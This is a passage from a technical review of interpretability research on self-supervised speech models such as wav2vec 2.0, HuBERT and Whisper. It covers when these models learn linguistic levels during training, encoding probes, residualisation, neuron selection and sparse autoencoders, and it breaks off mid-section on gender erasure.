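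To compare the levels, de Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each score and noted the training step at which the curve reached 95% of its maximum. In wav2vec 2.0 and the first-round HuBERT, acoustics came first, then phones, syllables and words as a group, and finally grammar. In the second-round HuBERT, the levels developed more in parallel, and phones and syllables came first, which are also the levels that layer 6 of the first-round model encodes best.

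The exact order within the middle group deserves less weight. Homophone accuracy starts at about 0.5 by chance, so if it ended at 0.6, it would reach 95% of its maximum (0.57) after only 70% of its improvement. A score that started at 0 would need 95% of its improvement to reach 95% of its maximum. If the criterion applies to raw scores, as the description suggests, this difference could help explain why homophones sometimes appear to come before word forms.

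de Heer Kloots and colleagues describe their evidence on the order as observational. Grammar comes last in every model, which might mean that a network has to distinguish words before it can relate them. To test this, they suggest suppressing information about word forms during training and checking whether grammar still develops.

Estimates of when phones appear depend on the measure. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the distances between vowels in wav2vec 2.0 match the number of phonological features on which they differ. They looked for a projection $B$ that minimises

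$$\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,\lVert (h_i-h_j)B\rVert^2 - d_{ij}\,\Big|$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two vowels and $d_{ij}$ is the number of differing features. On test speech, the rank correlation between the two distances reached 0.75, compared with 0.2 for an untrained network. The score rose gradually, and they place its emergence at about 90,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the figure of 10,000 from the Dutch models, which marks when most scores overtook a baseline and not when they came close to their final values.

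Orhan and colleagues also tested models trained on music, environmental sounds and French. All did worse than English models of the same size, so they conclude that the vowel geometry results from speech-specific processing. The weaker French results suggest that exposure to English matters as well as speech in general. They estimate that 8% of the environmental recordings contain speech. The Dutch study's baseline was probably trained on the same recordings, so comparisons with it may slightly understate what speech training adds.

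### Early boundaries and late phonemes

Tanibata and colleagues trained a HuBERT model and a wav2vec 2.0 model on LibriSpeech and probed every layer at checkpoints from step 100 onwards. After 100 steps, the probes already located phone boundaries nearly as well as at the end of training. By 10,000 steps, probes on the lowest two layers explained about 82% of the variance in F0, compared with about 90% at the end. Phoneme identity took much longer to emerge. The table gives F1 scores at the best layer.

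| Property and model | 100 steps | 50,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme identity, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Phoneme identity, HuBERT | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Stress, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Stress, HuBERT | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

wav2vec 2.0 seems to learn faster, but each of its updates used about 17.5 minutes of audio, compared with 4.6 minutes for HuBERT. After 50,000 updates it had processed nearly four times as much speech, so the table can't show which training method is quicker.

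Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order in which models learn the properties of speech depends on how far each property is from the acoustic signal, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues had proposed. The models learn phone boundaries early and phoneme identity late, though both concern individual sounds. Because of this, Tanibata and colleagues reject the idea that the models learn prosody first, as might be expected from infants, who respond to pitch and rhythm before they settle on the phonemes of their language.

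The contrast between boundaries and phoneme identity supports this, but it partly reflects differences in task difficulty. Guessing gives a much higher score with two classes than with 38, so a stress score of 0.6 after 100 steps is little evidence of learning. Tanibata and colleagues acknowledge the different chance levels and the lack of a non-speech control.

### HuBERT's second round is a new network

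Tanibata and colleagues also compared HuBERT's two training rounds after 250,000 updates each. Phonemes were easiest to recover from layer 5 in the first round and from layer 9 in the second, with both a linear probe and an MLP. The loss and the number of updates were the same, so the second round's new targets probably caused the shift.

In the first round, the peak layer led the next-best layer by less than 0.002, so averages over groups of layers are more informative.

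| Layers | Phoneme F1, round 1 | Phoneme F1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

However, these averages come from the end of each round, after 250,000 and 400,000 updates, so longer training may account for some of the gain. Each model also has only one run.

The gain from the second round varied between sounds. Affricates such as the "ch" of "chip" gained 0.18, but stops such as [p] gained only 0.02. Tanibata and colleagues suggest that sounds whose identity depends on context benefit most. The small gain for stops fits this explanation poorly, because their cues also spread into neighbouring sounds.

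The second-round HuBERT starts from new random weights and gets only the label of each 20 ms frame, a number from 1 to 500, from the first-round model. The change from layer 5 to layer 9 is therefore a difference between two networks with different targets, and it can't show information moving from one layer to another. The paper calls the change "re-localization" and plots both rounds on a single time axis, which makes it look as if phoneme information moved up through one network.

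Within a single training run of wav2vec 2.0, the best layer for phonemes moved from layer 1 to layers 7 and 8 by about 20,000 steps and stayed there, which fits the early settling of the Dutch models. The upper layers may simply have improved more than layer 1, so the shift doesn't show that layer 1 lost phoneme information.

### From training causes to mechanisms

These experiments show that changing HuBERT's targets changes which layers carry the most phone, word and speaker information, and that swapping its classification loss for a contrastive one has little effect. They don't show which property of the targets matters. Huo and Dunbar suggest that fixed labels may help, because wav2vec 2.0 has to learn to predict targets that keep changing. But fixed labels alone don't prevent the drop in scores, since first-round HuBERT also has them and its scores drop in much the same way. The acoustic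 content of the targets is a better candidate, because first-round HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have it in common. Training single-round models on equal numbers of clusters from different layers of one network would test this more directly.

Retraining also reveals little about how the finished network computes its output. HuBERT's last layer has to produce vectors that match cluster labels, and in the second round of training those labels already correlate strongly with phones. A probe could therefore read phones from the top layer simply because the output resembles the targets. The network might have identified the phone first and used it to choose the cluster, or it might have reached the cluster some other way, and both would give the same profile across layers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the phone information inside a trained model and see whether the predicted cluster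 changes.

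## How much of a representation a property accounts for

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) begins with the accuracy of linear probes on single frames of wav2vec 2.0 Base, which is 94.5% for the speaker and 70.3% for the phone, each at its best layer. The two figures aren't comparable, because the data contain about 250 speakers and only a few dozen phones, and the tasks differ in difficulty. Neither figure measures how much of the vector a property accounts for, because each probe uses only the information that helps it classify.

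The table gives percentages at selected layers, averaged over classes so that common phones don't dominate.

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 43.7 | 70.4 | 45.7 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 64.3 | 94.5 |
| Phone | 39.9 | 55.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

The speaker score is highest at the last layer, whereas Mohamed and colleagues found very low single-frame speaker accuracy in wav2vec 2.0's later layers. Fine-tuning probably explains the difference. Speaker accuracy falls towards the last layer in the version fine-tuned for speech recognition, and Mohamed and colleagues appear to have used that kind of model.

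### Predicting the vectors from the properties

An encoding probe predicts a layer's vectors from known properties, whereas the more usual decoding probe predicts a property from the vectors. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers predict brain activity from properties of what a person sees or hears. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, explain that a decoding probe tests whether a property is predictable from the activity and ignores all other variation, while an encoding probe measures how much of the variation the properties account for.

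Shen and colleagues describe each frame by five sets of properties:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements of a short stretch of sound, such as pitch, loudness and formants.
- **Phones:** the probability of each phone, estimated automatically from the audio.
- **Speaker:** a one-hot label.
- **Grammar:** the word's part of speech and role in the sentence, its depth in the syntax tree, its position, and the length of the sentence.
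- **Word:** 100 numbers from fastText, which represents each word by one fixed vector.

They fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to about 230,000 non-silent frames from LibriSpeech, a fifth of them held out for testing. The score is the unexplained variance (UV):

$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared distance of the vectors from their average, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is their total squared distance from the predictions. Shen and colleagues then measure the contribution of a set of properties as the rise in UV when they remove that set and fit the regression again.

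Here is an invented layer with three dimensions:

| Phone | Speaker | Layer vector |
|---|---|---|
| [s] | A | (3, 1, 1) |
| [s] | B | (3, −1, −1) |
| [m] | A | (−3, 1, −1) |
| [m] | B | (−3, −1, 1) |

The first coordinate depends on the phone and the second on the speaker. The third depends on the combination of phone and speaker, so a linear regression on the two labels can't predict it. Each vector's squared length is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11.

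| Labels in the regression | Unexplained | UV | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and speaker | 1 of 11 | 0.09 | – |
| Phone only | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Speaker only | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A decoding probe would read both labels perfectly, but the phone contributes nine times as much as the speaker.

The rise in UV measures only what a set adds to the others. Suppose the regression also had a label for voicing. [m] is voiced and [s] is voiceless, so this label would carry the same information as the phone label. Removing either label alone would leave UV at 0.09, while removing both would raise it to 0.91. Shen and colleagues also removed sets in pairs, which can reveal such overlaps.

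### Three versions of wav2vec 2.0

Shen and colleagues compared the base model with one version fine-tuned for speech recognition and another for speaker identification.

In the base and speech-recognition versions, removing the acoustic properties raised UV more at every layer than removing the speaker labels did. Removing the phone probabilities also raised UV more than removing the speaker labels. Speaker identity therefore accounts for only a modest part of the base model's representations, despite the 94.5% speaker-classification accuracy at its last layer. It accounts for even less in the speech-recognition version, where phones account for more of the upper layers, and acoustic properties for less, than in the base model.

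The speaker-identification version resembles the base model only in its lower layers. From about layer 7, removing the phones or the acoustics barely changes UV, while removing the speaker labels raises it to nearly 1. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of properties leaves very little unexplained. Even so, a decoding probe recovers phones from these layers much more accurately than always guessing the most common phone would.

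The invented layer shows how both results can be true. If the speaker coordinate took the values 30 and −30 instead of 1 and −1, the phone's contribution would drop from 0.82 to about 0.01. A linear probe would still identify every phone, because it could use the first coordinate alone.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the speaker-identification version on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that they analysed. Training a network to identify these speakers favours similar vectors for all of a speaker's frames, which one-hot speaker labels then predict well. A public speaker-identification model from the SUPERB benchmark didn't show the pattern and looked much like the base model. Shen and colleagues suggest that different training data or a different fine-tuning process could explain this. SUPERB's standard procedure may be a simpler explanation. It freezes the speech model and trains only a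 small classifier on top, so if the public model was trained this way, its layers are the same as the base model's. The result therefore comes from a single model, tested on the speakers it was trained to identify.

### What the contributions depend on

Shen and colleagues describe their probe as observational and note that a linear regression can miss non-linear relations, such as the third coordinate above. The results also depend on which properties they chose and how they described them. For example, the full list of phone probabilities explained more variance than a single phone label.

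The measured contribution of a set of properties also depends on the set's size. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, reduced the word contribution to about 57% of its original value, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29%. Ivanova and colleagues had warned that a richer set of properties will usually fit better, even if it offers little insight.

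The speaker labels take up more columns than any other set, so size can't explain why they contribute so little. The acoustic set could not have substituted for them to any great extent either, since the speaker could be identified from it only 6% of the time. Shen and colleagues also tried shuffling a set across frames instead of removing it, which keeps the number of columns the same, and the results hardly changed.

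The same method can separate grammar from word identity. Decoding probes often fail to distinguish the two because many words almost always have the same part of speech. In the base and speech-recognition versions, removing the grammatical properties raised UV even with the word vectors in the regression. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what the words explain. But the grammar set includes word position and sentence length, which the word vectors barely predict ($R^2$ of about 0.01), so some of the set's contribution could come from these two properties.

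### Counting directions instead of variance

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measured how many directions a property occupies in layer 11 of HuBERT. They looked for a set of directions that contains all the information about the property. A probe should predict the property as well from those directions as from the whole layer, and should do no better than always guessing the most common label when given only the rest of the layer.

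Phones nearly met this standard with 39 directions, one per phone. Speakers did not meet it, since 40 directions estimated from 40 speakers missed much of what distinguishes 40 other speakers. Estimating the directions from 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Using more directions, up to 700, steadily captured more of the differences between speakers, but also more phone information. Naowarat and colleagues removed as many as 500 speaker directions out of 768 with hardly any loss of phone accuracy.

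Random directions also preserved phone information much better than speaker information. This agrees with the finding that phones affect wav2vec 2.0's representations more than speakers do, although the model and method differ.

The directions that a trained phone probe uses contain nearly all of a layer's phone information. But when Naowarat and colleagues removed those directions, a new probe still recovered much of it from the remaining directions. The layer stores phone information redundantly, and a probe finds only one of several ways to read it, so a probe's weights don't show where a layer keeps a property.

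### Subtracting the phoneme

Residualisation uses the same reversed regression to remove a property. In their September 2026 study of words, Huo and Dunbar predicted each frame's vector from its phoneme label and kept what was left over:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \hat{m}_{p(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the phoneme at frame $t$, and $\hat{m}_{p}$ is the regression's prediction for that phoneme, approximately the average vector of its frames. If two frames of [s] have values of 4 and 6 on some dimension and two frames of [m] have 0 and 2, subtracting each phoneme's average leaves −1 and 1 for both phonemes.

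Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average vectors. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the same research group, EleutherAI, adds that when the labels are known, the smallest change that makes these averages equal is to subtract the least-squares prediction of each vector from its label.

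After a perfect subtraction, a phoneme probe should therefore score 11.6%, the frequency of the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar's probes scored higher at every layer. The table gives their accuracies after the subtraction, with and without first standardising each dimension to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Layer | HuBERT, standardised | HuBERT, not standardised | wav2vec 2.0, standardised | wav2vec 2.0, not standardised |
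|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

With standardisation, accuracy falls from above 0.7 to between 0.26 and 0.36 in most Transformer layers, but rises from 0.46 to 0.78 in HuBERT's last convolutional layer.

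### Why some phoneme information remains

Much of the remainder comes from Huo and Dunbar's decision to fit the regression without frames from single-phoneme words, such as "a". For these words, subtracting the phoneme's average could also subtract the word. Leaving the frames out means that the predictions are not quite the averages of all the frames. When Huo and Dunbar included them, phoneme accuracy dropped below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models. The remainder in the convolutional layer and the last two Transformer layers is still unexplained.

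Huo and Dunbar suggest that standardisation matters because the vectors of different phonemes have differently shaped distributions, which a classifier can use. But by the theorem, a linear classifier can't use differences in shape if the averages are equal, so the high scores without standardisation suggest that the averages still differ.

The regression's penalty could produce such differences if the regression has no separate constant term. Suppose every frame has a value of 10 on some dimension, give or take 0.001, whatever the phoneme, so the dimension carries no phoneme information. If the penalty shrinks the prediction for a rare phoneme by 0.1%, to 9.99, the subtraction leaves that phoneme's frames at about 0.01. This is ten times the normal variation, so a probe can pick them out. Standardising first would prevent this by setting the overall average to 0.

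Subtraction can add information about the label it is meant to remove, because the amount subtracted depends on the label. The risk is greater with non-linear classifiers, which can use differences in the shape of the distributions. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) used a decision tree to predict whether bank customers would take up an offer. They regressed the answer itself out of the data, which should have made prediction harder, but the tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. Logistic regression, a linear method, did worse after the removal. EleutherAI also warns against training deep networks on vectors edited in this way, so an MLP probe would be a poor check on whether residualisation has worked.

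Removal also tends to be less complete on new data. LEACE removed speaker information completely, as the theorem predicts, when Naowarat and colleagues estimated speaker directions from the same recordings they used to train the probe. When they estimated the directions from other speakers, the probe still recovered a good deal of speaker information.

### Words without their phonemes

Huo and Dunbar's word probe used a single frame to predict one of 8,217 words. Subtracting the current phoneme hardly changed how the probe's accuracy varied across layers. Accuracy still peaked in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

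Their stricter test, which subtracts three-phoneme sequences, lowered word accuracy substantially in most layers but had a mixed effect in those four layers. Even for the words whose accuracy fell most in those four, it stayed well above 50.3%, the score for always choosing the most common word that contains the three phonemes.

That comparison also accounts for the incomplete removal of phoneme information. A probe with perfect information about all three phonemes, and nothing else, could score at most 50.3%, so leftover phoneme information can't explain a higher score.

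Longer strings of phonemes could still explain it. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge this but did not subtract longer strings because many would be too rare to average reliably. They argue that the training task doesn't require that much context, since a 200 ms mask covers only about three phonemes and the targets come from clusters of frames without context. The second point holds only for HuBERT's first round of training. The published model learned from clusters of layer 6 vectors, which can contain information from the whole utterance.

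The remaining word information may include meaning. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) cites evidence that speech models encode some sentence meaning beyond the identity of the words, though they perform worse than text models at language understanding.

Results from brain recordings are less favourable. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) used wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper representations to predict the brain activity of six people who heard and read the same stories. After residualisation removed simple properties of the stories, such as the number of phonemes and the spectrum, the representations still predicted activity in early auditory areas but no longer in areas that process language at a later stage. Telling words apart may not require the information that matters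 in those later areas.

Subtracting phoneme information by residualisation also modestly improved the clustering of word-like segments. Huo and Dunbar divided speech into these segments wherever neighbouring frames of HuBERT's layer 9 differed sharply, then used k-means to sort them into 13,967 clusters. They scored each clustering by how much the phoneme strings within a cluster differ, where 0 is best. Subtracting phonemes improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463 with settings from earlier work, but only from 0.443 to 0.439 with the settings that had given the best score without subtraction. Subtracting three-phoneme sequences made the score worse. K-means may benefit from subtracting phonemes because, unlike a linear probe, it has no way to down-weight the variation they cause.

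### Explained variance and use

An encoding probe puts different properties on a common scale, and residualisation tests whether one property is readable without another that usually accompanies it. An ordinary decoding probe does neither. But encoding probes and residualisation don't show that the network uses a property. An encoding probe doesn't change the model, and residualisation edits the vectors after the model has finished running, so only the new probe or clustering algorithm processes the edited vectors.

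A large share of the variance isn't evidence that a model uses a property either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of binary inputs, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. In the last layer before the outputs, the easy property explained over half of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*.

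Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Properties that were rarer in the training data also explained less variance, and in Transformers trained on sentences, properties with more possible values tended to explain more. The size and direction of these biases varied with the architecture. Acoustic properties may therefore contribute so much in wav2vec 2.0 partly because they are simple to compute and because they are learned early, as Tanibata and colleagues found for pitch.

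Lampinen and colleagues also edited the layer while the network was running. Adding or subtracting a vector for one property reversed the network's output for that property and, unless the edit was extremely large, left its output for the other property unchanged. The network was therefore using both properties. Reversing the output for the hard property took a much smaller edit, even though that property explained far less of the variance.

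## Neurons, sparse features and interventions

Lampinen and colleagues edited a layer of their small networks while the networks were running, and found that the networks used both properties. Researchers have tried similar edits in speech models, on single neurons, sparse features, attention heads and sets of connections. The clearest effects on a model's output concern gender, emotion and intonation. Some evidence shows effects on phones too, but most of it comes from fine-tuned models or from classifiers that researchers added on top.

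### What a neuron is

The feed-forward network in each Transformer block reworks one frame at a time. In base-size models it expands a frame's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function $f$, and compresses the result back to 768:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1^\top)\,W_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is row $i$ of $W_2$. Each of the 3,072 terms belongs to one neuron. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the frame matches $k_i$, and applying $f$ to it gives the amount of $v_i$ that the neuron adds to the output.

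Suppose $k_i$ is (1, 0), $v_i$ is (0, 2), and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the frame (3, 1), the match is 3, so the neuron adds (0, 6). For the frame (−3, 1), the match is −3, which $f$ replaces with zero, so the neuron adds nothing. If a researcher sets $v_i$ to zero, the neuron adds nothing for any frame, and the other neurons in that block work as before.

### Selecting neurons for phones, gender and pitch

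Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for neurons that respond to particular groups of sounds or speakers. They worked mainly with MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. Their selection has four steps:

1. In every frame, count the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute values as active. That is about 31 of 3,072.
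2. For each phone, list the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames.
3. Assign a neuron to a group, such as vowels, if it is on the lists of at least 80% of the group's phones.
4. Discard any neuron that belongs to more than one group.

Phones are grouped into vowels, voiced consonants and voiceless consonants. For gender, there are separate lists for each phone as spoken by women and by men. For pitch, there are three ranges, divided at about 129 and 180 Hz.

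The threshold in step 2 is low. In each frame, 1% of neurons are active, so the average neuron is active in exactly 1% of any phone's frames, and a neuron passes if it is even slightly above that average. The 80% rule makes it less likely that a neuron passes by chance, but a "vowel neuron" can still be inactive in most vowel frames.

The lists for phones of the same class resembled each other in all layers, most clearly in layer 8. The gender and pitch groups were most distinct in the first two layers and the last. Lin and colleagues also ran this comparison on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The comparison worked for most properties, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low on gender and pitch.

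### Pruning and erasing the selected neurons

To test whether the selected neurons matter, Lin and colleagues deleted about 80% of MelHuBERT's neurons and kept the ones for phones, gender and pitch. As a baseline, they deleted the neurons with the smallest weights. They then resumed self-supervised training of both pruned models. The model that kept the selected neurons lost less accuracy at recognising phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing F0. They also pruned a MelHuBERT fine-tuned to recognise phones until about 5% of its neurons remained, and keeping only the phone neurons helped there too.

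The extra training makes this weaker evidence about the original model, because the remaining neurons can learn to perform the functions of the deleted ones. The result shows that the selected neurons are a good set to keep, but not that the unpruned model relied on them.

An erasure test avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues took a MelHuBERT model fine-tuned to identify speakers, set the $v_i$ of one gender's neurons to zero, and did not train it further. The table gives the rise in speaker-identification error, in percentage points.

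| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female | 4.1 | 18.58 |

General damage to the network would have raised both columns by similar amounts, so the model clearly uses these neurons more to identify speakers of one gender than the other. The neurons don't necessarily encode gender itself, since many of MelHuBERT's gender neurons are also pitch neurons, and erasing neurons that respond to high voices would mostly harm the recognition of women.

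The test concerns gender rather than phones, and it used a model fine-tuned for speaker identification. Fine-tuning made the gender and pitch groups much more distinct, so erasing the same kind of neurons in the self-supervised model might be less selective.

### Speaker information without speaker labels

The selection method works poorly for individual speakers, because hardly any neurons pass step 4 when there are many groups. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the labels with clusters. The researchers used k-means to sort MelHuBERT's layer 9 frames into three clusters, which roughly correspond to broad classes of phones. They also sorted whole recordings into two clusters by i-vectors, which summarise a voice and need no labels. One cluster was 97% male and the other 90% female.

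They then pruned MelHuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 in a single step, keeping on average 867 and 780 neurons per layer. All figures are percentages.

| Neurons kept | MelHuBERT, speaker accuracy | MelHuBERT, phone error | wav2vec 2.0, speaker accuracy | wav2vec 2.0, phone error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0 | 8.2 | 75.2 | 5.7 |
| Largest weights | 54.1 | 9.1 | 63.4 | 11.2 |
| Chosen by clusters | 63.0 | 9.1 | 70.7 | 11.3 |
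| Chosen by phone and gender labels | 58.3 | 9.0 | 66.1 | 9.7 |

Neurons chosen by clusters preserved most of the speaker accuracy but did not help with phones. When Lin and colleagues pruned gradually to 512 neurons per layer, the advantage in speaker accuracy shrank to one or two points. Neurons chosen using phone and gender labels reduced wav2vec 2.0's phone error from 11.2% to 9.7%. This is modest evidence that neurons selected partly for phones matter to phone recognition in one of the standard models.

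The neurons selected using clusters for broad phone classes also matter for identifying speakers. Without them, MelHuBERT's speaker accuracy after gradual pruning dropped from 52.7% to 48.8%, slightly more than without the i-vector neurons (49.9%). The study doesn't include HuBERT or WavLM because gradual pruning needs their training targets, which their developers haven't released.

### One dimension that dominates every probe

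Some papers also call each of the 768 dimensions of a layer's output a "neuron". In *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025) trained probes for voicing, frication and nasality on each of the 13 sets of vectors from WavLM Base, then calculated how much each dimension contributed to each probe's predictions. Dimension 414 contributed the most in 38 of the 39 probes and the second most in the other.

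They suggest that WavLM concentrates phonetic information in a few dimensions, but the method could produce the same ranking for a dimension with hardly any. Integrated gradients, the method they used, gives dimension $j$ of a vector $h$ the score

$$h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha h)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probe's output. The score is proportional to $h_j$, so a dimension with a large and nearly constant value can rank first just by acting as an offset. The signs are consistent with this. Dimension 414 pushed the probes towards "voiced", which is common in speech, and away from "fricative" and "nasal", which are rarer. Its correlations with formant measurements in layers 1 and 12 suggest that it does vary, but replacing it with its average and retesting the probes would be a simple check. Even then, the result would only concern what the probes use, because WavLM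 itself runs unchanged.

### Listening to Whisper's neurons

Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, labelled neurons in Whisper tiny, the 39-million-parameter version, by listening to the sounds that activated them. For each neuron, Reid found the moments in 10,000 two-second clips that produced the strongest response and amplified them. Of the first 50 neurons in the third encoder block, Reid labelled 37 with a speech sound or short sequence, such as "m", "p" or "st". Two responded to noise and one to a microphone being switched on. Reid could not identify what the other ten responded to.

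Neurons look more selective than they are if only their strongest responses are examined. When Reid listened to weaker responses too, a neuron for "sh" also responded to "ch" and "j", and a neuron for hard "c" also responded to "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. The mixtures are fairly orderly phonetically. Hard "c" and "g" are [k] and [g], which differ only in voicing, and "sh", "ch" and "j" are all made just behind the upper gum ridge. Such neurons may respond to a place of articulation rather than to a mixture of unrelated phones. Reid's method can't determine which, because it doesn't count how often each neuron responds to each phone.

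Reid also intervened on attention in Whisper, which pads each recording to 30 seconds, or 1,500 frames, and normally lets every frame attend to all the others. Reid limited each frame to its nearest neighbours and had the model transcribe the opening of a talk show. With 75 frames on either side (1.5 seconds), the transcript was still recognisable, though the first words were missing and others were garbled. With 50 frames it broke down after half a sentence, with 20 only three words remained, and with 10 there was no text at all.

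This suggests that Whisper's encoder depends mostly on nearby sound, although information can travel 1.5 seconds in each of its four layers, or up to six seconds in total. The encoder's output is more clearly local. When Reid replaced half a second of it with the vectors for silent padding, the words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the middle of the transcript and the rest stayed the same.

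### How a sparse autoencoder works

If single neurons respond to several sounds, the network may represent properties along directions that don't match individual neurons. It may also represent more properties than the layer has dimensions, which is possible if only a few occur at a time. For example, three directions fit into two dimensions at equal angles: $u_1$ = (1, 0), $u_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $u_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87). A frame that has only the second property, with strength 2, is (−1, 1.74). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the 2, which is the correct strength. If two of the properties occur at once, their directions interfere and this method gives the wrong strength for both.

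A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. It expands a vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and $\sigma$ sets all but the largest values of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one sparse feature, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that feature is active.

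In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT Base and every encoder layer of Whisper small. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer, and about 50 features are active in each frame.

### Do the same sparse features come back?

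If sparse features reflect how a model represents sound, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer from different random weights should find similar ones. Aparin and colleagues matched two sparse features if they were active on largely the same parts of LibriSpeech. Their summary, that over 50% of features are stable, holds for HuBERT only in the later layers. The table converts their counts to percentages of the 6,144 sparse features.

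| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in a second HuBERT autoencoder | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Matched in a Whisper autoencoder | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

In layer 1, the sparse features depend almost entirely on the random starting weights, so describing any one feature reveals little about HuBERT. In the last layer, half of the features reappear in a second run, but only 3% have a counterpart in Whisper, which suggests the two models divide up sound differently. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives.

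### Sparse features for phonemes

Aparin and colleagues gave a sparse feature a phoneme label if that phoneme made up more than half of the frames in which it was active. On new recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active sparse feature had the right label. By this measure, the last layers of Whisper and HuBERT reached 0.92 and 0.89.

These figures look like probe accuracies, but high values are easier to achieve. A frame can have dozens of active sparse features, and if one is labelled /s/ and another /z/, the frame counts as correct whether the actual phoneme is /s/ or /z/. A stricter test would use the sparse features to predict a single phoneme for each frame.

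A removal experiment suggests that phoneme information is spread across many features. Using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues removed, one by one, the sparse features that best distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels. They had to remove 1,152 features (19%) to make "A" nearly unrecognisable to a classifier. Recognition of the other vowels stayed high until they had removed over 27%, so the vowels are somewhat separate, but by a narrow margin. According to Aparin and colleagues, text models often lose a concept after only tens of removals. The spread is consistent with Naowarat and colleagues' finding that HuBERT stores phone information redundantly.

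In the "A" experiment, only the added classifier processed the edited vectors. Aparin and colleagues, by contrast, changed a model's behaviour by editing 100 sparse features at the end of Whisper's encoder. Whisper sometimes produces transcripts for recordings that contain no speech. The edit reduced false speech detections in such recordings by about 70%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. An edit three times as strong raised the word error rate to 98.4%. Whisper's decoder therefore responds to these features, but they concern whether anyone is speaking, not which phone they are saying.

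### Erasing gender before each layer

If a model relies on a property, removing it should harm the output. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, tested this for speaker gender in large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both fine-tuned to transcribe speech. They applied LEACE, the erasure method from Belrose and colleagues, at each layer and passed the edited vectors on to the next. After every erasure, a linear probe predicted the speaker's gender little better than chance.

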